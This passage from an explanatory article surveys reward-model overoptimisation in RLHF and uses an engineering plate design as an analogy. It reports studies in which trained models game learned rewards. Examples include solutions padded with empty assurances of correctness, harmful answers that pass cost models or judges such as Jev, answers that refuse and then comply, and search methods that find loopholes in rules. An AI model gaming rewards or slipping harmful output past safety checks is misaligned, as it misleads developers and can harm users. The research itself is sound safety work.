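The ensemble did worse on all four summary tasks. On the two instruction tasks, training against a single reward model made the answers worse than the starting model's, and the ensemble prevented most or all of that loss but produced no real gain. Several of the ensemble's results come from one run. Using smaller members also handicaps the ensemble, although larger members did not help the 1B model.

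Ono and colleagues got the best result in five of the six settings with a method that needs only one reward model. The method finds the smallest change to the reward model that would move an answer from above average to below average, or the reverse, and gives less weight to answers that a tiny change would move. On the first task in the table, it raised the figure to 60.0 per cent.

### Bringing in new judgements

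Finding an error that all the models in an ensemble share takes information from outside the ensemble, because the error doesn't show up in their scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The reward was the probability that an AI judge would reply "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent in a short run, but in much longer runs it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become full of empty assurances that the answer was right.

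Averaging four judges from different model families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. In runs with a single judge, giving the judge the true answers to 10 per cent of the training problems kept accuracy stable. With true answers to 1 per cent, accuracy declined only slightly.

Where no answer key exists, developers can collect new human judgements on the trained model's answers and refit the reward model, as engineers do with infill. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit. If α and β stay the same and a training run of total distance d is split into k equal rounds, the final gold reward is βd·ln k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd.

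Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model as the judge. Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains became small after the third, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried. Refitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones.

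They also compared ways of starting each new round. Going back to the original language model was reliable, but it limited how far the optimisation could go. Models that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even though the reward model had improved.

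## Penalties and the choice of optimiser when the surrogate is a reward model

Developers can add two quite different penalties when they train a language model against learned scores. The KL penalty charges for moving away from the starting model, whatever the answers contain. A harm penalty charges for answers that a second learned model, called a cost model, predicts to be harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the two side by side:

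maximise (average learned reward) − β × KL, subject to (average learned cost) ≤ τ

Here τ is the highest average cost allowed. In the plate example, the KL penalty resembles a limit on distance from the tested plates, and the learned cost resembles the predicted stress.

### What a KL penalty leaves open

The KL-penalised problem has an exact solution, which Aminian and colleagues give. For each answer:

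new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

An answer that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. But the formula has no term for harm, so the penalty gives little protection against harmful answers that the starting model already writes often.

Suppose half of a model's answers to some prompt are harmful, and the reward model scores these one point higher because they are more detailed. With β = 0.2, the odds of a harmful answer rise by a factor of e⁵, or 148, and its probability rises from 50 to 99.3 per cent. Even a model that always gave harmful answers would have a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69. In the gold-reward experiments described earlier, training was still useful at much larger KL divergences.

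### Safe RLHF

The best-known method that adds a learned harm constraint is Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback). In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They fitted a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels.

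The labels give the cost model a fixed pass mark, which an ordinary reward model lacks. Training uses 1/(1 + e^(−cost)) as the probability that people would label the answer unsafe. A cost of zero therefore means a 50 per cent chance of that label, a cost of 2 means 88 per cent, and a cost of −2 means 12 per cent.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost instead, using a Lagrange multiplier λ as in the augmented Lagrangian. Each answer's effective score is its reward minus λ times its cost. The program raises λ while the average cost is over the limit and lowers it once the average is under.

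Even if the cost model is perfect, a limit on the average cost can allow a serious failure. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero although one answer in ten is harmful.

The cost model's own errors cause the same problem as on the plate. In this invented example, a user asks for something dangerous, and the model can give one of three answers:

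| Answer | Reward | Learned cost | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −2 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmful, predicted harmful | 3 | 2 | 1 | −17 |
| Harmful, predicted harmless | 3 | −2 | 5 | 23 |

Raising λ eliminates the harmful answer that the cost model detects, but the undetected one stays three points ahead of the refusal at any λ. The penalty term even raises its score, because its learned cost is negative.

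Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and collected new labels on the current model's answers before each round. From the second round, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that human labellers judged harmful fell from 53.1 per cent to 2.5 per cent. The adjustable multiplier also did better than seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, with GPT-4 as the judge.

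The first round's cost model correctly classified 95.6 per cent of its test answers as safe or unsafe, and the cost models for the next two rounds classified 84.5 and 85.9 per cent correctly. Each model had its own test data, so the figures don't show a single model getting worse. The later data probably contained harder cases, because the obvious harm had gone and the prompts had become more adversarial. As with infill, the new labels covered the answers that the optimised model was giving.

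### Harmful answers that pass the cost model

A harmful answer that the cost model scores as safe is the counterpart of a false-feasible design. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) counted such answers. They trained a rival to Safe RLHF's cost model on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, without any comparisons between answers, and used it to train a language model. They then had this model and a Safe RLHF model answer 1,000 prompts, scored the answers with both cost models, and had experts judge them.

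| Answers from | Cost model | Answers passed | Judged unsafe | Share of passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF model | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Safe RLHF model | Rival | 786 | 72 | 9.2 |
| Rival model | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 | 5.7 |
| Rival model | Rival | 898 | 56 | 6.2 |

Between 6 and 9 per cent of the answers that passed were unsafe, whichever cost model scored them. The cost models differed much more in how many safe answers they wrongly rejected. Experts considered at least 714 of the Safe RLHF model's answers safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model passed only 86 of these. One rejected answer merely told a novelist that a character without a lockpick should call a locksmith.

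Pandit and colleagues blame sensitivity to alarming words and training on comparisons. When people compare two harmless answers, training still raises the cost of the slightly worse one. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

The gap is surprisingly large, given that Dai and colleagues' final model passed a version of their own cost model most of the time. Different prompts or a different way of applying the threshold could explain some of it. The rival cost model also had an advantage because its training labels followed its developers' definition of harm. A version of the Safe RLHF cost model fitted to all three rounds of data is still in use, for example as the harm signal in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

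Pandit and colleagues also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the average cost:

maximise (average reward) − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

This is the plate's static penalty applied to an average cost. They prove that if rewards lie between −R and R, a weight of at least R/ε keeps the average cost within ε of the limit at the optimum. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the weight must be at least 100. The guarantee covers only the learned cost. An equivalent guarantee for the plate would ensure only a predicted stress of 20 MPa, which the 3.83 mm plate has.

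Human judges preferred the new model to the Safe RLHF model in 59 per cent of comparisons for harmlessness and 54 per cent for helpfulness, counting ties as half. The cost model and the penalty changed together, so these figures don't show which change helped. In another test, the new cost model itself classified 106 of 120 answers to deliberately manipulative prompts as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) proposes a constraint that should hold with high probability, but its plots of harmful and harmless answers also rely on the cost model trained for the study. If that model misses a harmful answer, the plots show it as safe.

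### What happens to missed harm during training

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tracked the harm that a judge model missed over the course of training. Their main judge, a commercial model called Jev, returns the probability that an answer helps to cause harm. They treated a verdict as confident if its probability of being right was at least 93 per cent. Of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, Jev confidently passed 30 (11 per cent). It never confidently flagged a harmless answer.

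They then trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. Two other AI judges, which played no part in the reward, scored the answers so that the researchers could measure how much harm Jev was missing. They tracked two quantities:

- the amount of missed harm, as a percentage of all answers to harmful prompts
- the share of the remaining harm that Jev confidently missed

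According to the main reference judge, the amount of harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs with this reward, significantly in seven. In the main run it fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent. The share of the remaining harm that Jev missed rose in most comparisons, because training removed the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. A developer looking only at the share would conclude that training was producing more harmful answers that Jev missed, although there were fewer than before.

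The result changed when the reward was 1 for a harm probability below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With the same judge and language model, missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. A standard test with harmful requests would not have revealed this, because their success rate still fell from 29 per cent to about 16 per cent.

For the plate, all the heavy penalties gave much the same result because none applied to a design predicted to pass. By contrast, the probability reward still penalises answers that pass. An answer with a harm probability of 0.3 scores 0.7 and one with 0.01 scores 0.99, whereas the binary reward gives both a score of 1. Training on the probability reward therefore continues to favour answers that look clearly harmless, much as a safety margin would. The binary reward also provided less information for training, which compares eight answers to the same prompt.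 For 92 per cent of harmful prompts, all eight received the same binary score, compared with 70 to 75 per cent with the probability reward.

The runs with the probability reward may give more reassuring results than other kinds of training would. Answers to harmful prompts earned nothing for being helpful, so increasing the reward did little to move the model towards the limit. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, a more useful answer to a dangerous question can earn a higher reward, just as a thinner plate has a better objective value.

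The choice of judge also mattered. When Lee and colleagues used an open safety classifier called WildGuard for the reward, missed harm rose from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent in one of two runs according to one reference judge, but did not change according to the other judge. Most of the answers that caused the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

Using a second judge to check the first helped less than expected. WildGuard missed 16 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, and another classifier missed 15. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, each would have missed about three. In a later sample, people labelled ten confidently passed answers as harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught one.

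The reference judges also overstated the problem. People considered only 13 per cent of the answers harmful when Jev had confidently passed them and the main reference judge had flagged them as at least controversial. The two labellers often disagreed, and they did not both initially choose "harmful" for any of the ten missed answers. Some of Jev's apparent errors may be cases where the right label is unclear.

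### Does the optimiser matter?

For engineering surrogates, the choice of optimiser mattered less than access to true tests. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared four search methods on a language-model task, allowing each the same number of answers. The study used 72 simulated settings, such as airline ticketing or drug patents. In each, a language model proposes a strategy and a second, frozen model scores it using written rules. The researchers counted how many of the known loopholes in each setting the search found. In the historical settings, the loopholes were real ones that authorities later closed.

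| Method | Historical (%) | Synthetic (%) | Fictional (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the historical settings, evolutionary search found slightly more than the others in the synthetic ones, and best-of-n found the most in the fictional ones. No method was consistently the safest. Best-of-n also ran under different conditions, because it drew all its answers at once, whereas for the other methods each loophole was closed after it had been used.

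Liu and colleagues also multiplied the negative terms in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the search eventually found, probably because a good loophole avoids the penalties. A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, made only a marginal difference in the three settings where they tried it. A language model produced the scores by applying fixed rules, so the experiment is about gaps in rules rather than errors in a reward model learned from human preferences.

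### Evolution strategies on a language model's parameters

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report that an evolution strategy is less prone than reinforcement learning to exploit a reward. Their method changes all of a language model's parameters, which number in the billions. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to the parameters of each.
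2. Have every copy answer the training prompts and score the answers.
3. Rescale the 30 scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. Move the model's parameters by a small multiple of the average noise, weighted by these scores.

If θ stands for the parameters, εₙ for the noise in copy n, Zₙ for its rescaled score and α for the step size, the update is:

θ_new = θ + α × (1/30) × Σ Zₙεₙ

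The method moves the parameters towards noise that raised the score and away from noise that lowered it. Unlike CMA-ES, it keeps the size and shape of the noise fixed.

To look for side effects, Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. For the prompt "Name one primary color", the target was "Red", and the reward was minus the difference in length between the answer and the target. Any three characters therefore earn full marks. They compared the evolution strategy with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The averages below come from up to four runs per setting, with rewards on a scale where higher is better:

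| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 | 0.86 | Yes |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 | Yes |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 | No |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 | No |
| Evolution strategy, less noise | 0.889 | 0.27 | No |
| Evolution strategy, more noise | 0.919 | 0.81 | No |

In some GRPO runs with little or no KL penalty, the model produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The table's averages exclude those runs. The evolution strategy produced no such strings in its four runs, although it had no KL penalty. Its rewards were as high as GRPO's, so weak search doesn't explain the difference. But four runs are too few to show that the method is reliable, because one that fails in 30 per cent of runs would still complete four without a failure about a quarter of the time.

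According to Qiu and colleagues, the evolution strategy is harder to mislead mainly because it optimises the average score of many slightly altered copies of a model rather than the score of one model. Suppose a trick scores 1.0, but only a fifth of the copies can still perform it and the rest score 0.3. The average is then 0.44, so the strategy favours a genuine solution whose copies all score about 0.85. Qiu and colleagues add that researchers still need to work out what mechanisms cause the differences between the two methods.

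The reward in this experiment was a fixed rule about length, not a learned model. The rule's flaw was also easy to exploit by accident, because one odd symbol could earn a high score. A learned reward model often has broader errors, such as a general preference for long answers. If every copy in the cloud can score higher by writing more, averaging over the cloud does not remove that gain. Averaging three parents in CMA-ES failed on the plate for the same reason. This evidence therefore leaves open whether evolution strategies reduce overoptimisation of a learned reward.

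Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested the related finding that evolution strategies stay closer to the starting model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, including arithmetic puzzles and chemistry questions. After the first task, the evolution strategy had moved the model's answers on that task less than GRPO had, with a KL divergence of 0.21 compared with 0.38. On later tasks, the evolution strategy caused the larger shifts. Training on mathematics, for example, shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 under the evolution strategy and by 0.01 under GRPO. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy and rose slightly with GRPO, though the evolution strategy did better on a test of following instructions.

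Their explanation is that most parameters have little effect on any one task, so the noise pushes them about at random. For d parameters, T iterations and N copies, they derive that the distance travelled should be about:

distance = α × √(dT/N)

With the settings Hoy and colleagues used (α = 0.00075, 4 billion parameters, 100 iterations and 30 copies), this gives a distance of 87, and the measured distance after the first task was 87.3. GRPO reached similar accuracy after moving a distance of 1.0. The random movement is harmless for the current task but can disturb other abilities. Hoy and colleagues did not test whether either method exploited a flawed reward.

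### Genetic, swarm and Bayesian searches

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used the genetic algorithm NSGA-II and learned scores to evolve small sets of add-on parameters for a 7-billion-parameter chat model. A reward model scored helpfulness, the safety classifier Llama Guard scored harmlessness, and a set of 100 questions measured truthfulness. The main version gave safe answers to 91.2 per cent of adversarial prompts, compared with 88.8 per cent for CMA-ES and 89.7 per cent for the conventional method with the highest overall quality.

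Llama Guard, the classifier that the genetic algorithm had optimised against, also scored those answers. If the search had found answers that Llama Guard wrongly passes, they would have raised the safety score. The highest figure, 93.8 per cent, comes from a version chosen for its safety score from an archive that held 187 versions on average, so the optimizer's curse applies as well. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human evaluation. Their results support the claim that a population finds more varied models, but they can't show whether it exploits learned scores more or less than other methods do.

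A particle swarm can search over language models in the same way, with each particle's position representing a set of parameters. This search would have the same danger of a false global best.

Bayesian methods suit the reward model better than the search, since a Gaussian process would have great difficulty learning a function of billions of parameters from a few tests. A Bayesian reward model would give each answer a standard deviation as well as a score, and training could penalise a high standard deviation, as the cautious ensemble rules penalise disagreement. This penalty would not help with answers like the 30 that Jev passed, where the judge was confident and wrong.

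### Where the comparison with engineering breaks down

Training produces a distribution of answers rather than a single design, so the useful measure is how often the answers are harmful. If none of 300 randomly chosen answers is harmful, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent for prompts of that kind. But a rate of 1 per cent would still mean 10,000 harmful answers per million such prompts, and users may send prompts unlike those in the test, for which the rate could be higher.

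Whether an answer is safe is also less settled than the stress in a plate, which has a definite value even if a simulation gets it slightly wrong. In the Safe RLHF project, people agreed on safety only 66.5 per cent of the time. In the study by Lee and colleagues, agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Definitions of "unsafe" differ too. Pandit and colleagues count any answer with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intention, so a chemistry lesson that passes under one set of guidelines could fail under theirs. Asking more people gives a more precise estimate of how many object, but somebody still has to decide how many objections make an answer unacceptable.

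The number of dimensions changes which safeguards are practical. An engineer with three variables can simulate all eight corners of the design space, and even the stellarator study had only 81 variables. With billions of parameters, no sample comes close to covering the space, and distance within it means little. Hoy and colleagues trained two models that moved in nearly unrelated directions, one about 90 times as far as the other, yet both models, and those on the straight line between them, were about equally accurate on the trained tasks. A limit on distance in parameter space would have accepted one and rejected the other despite their similar accuracy, so developers measure changes in the answers instead.

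Sometimes there may be no true test. A program can check an arithmetic puzzle, and people can usually tell whether a short summary matches its source. A strategy is much harder to judge when its effects depend on how companies and regulators respond over several years. Liu and colleagues used a simulator with fixed rules because people and language models judged such consequences inconsistently. The simulator made the scores repeatable, but it can't show what the strategies would do in the real world. A developer in this position has no tested answer to go back to, unlike an engineer who distrusts a surrogate and can return to the best plate that has passed its test.
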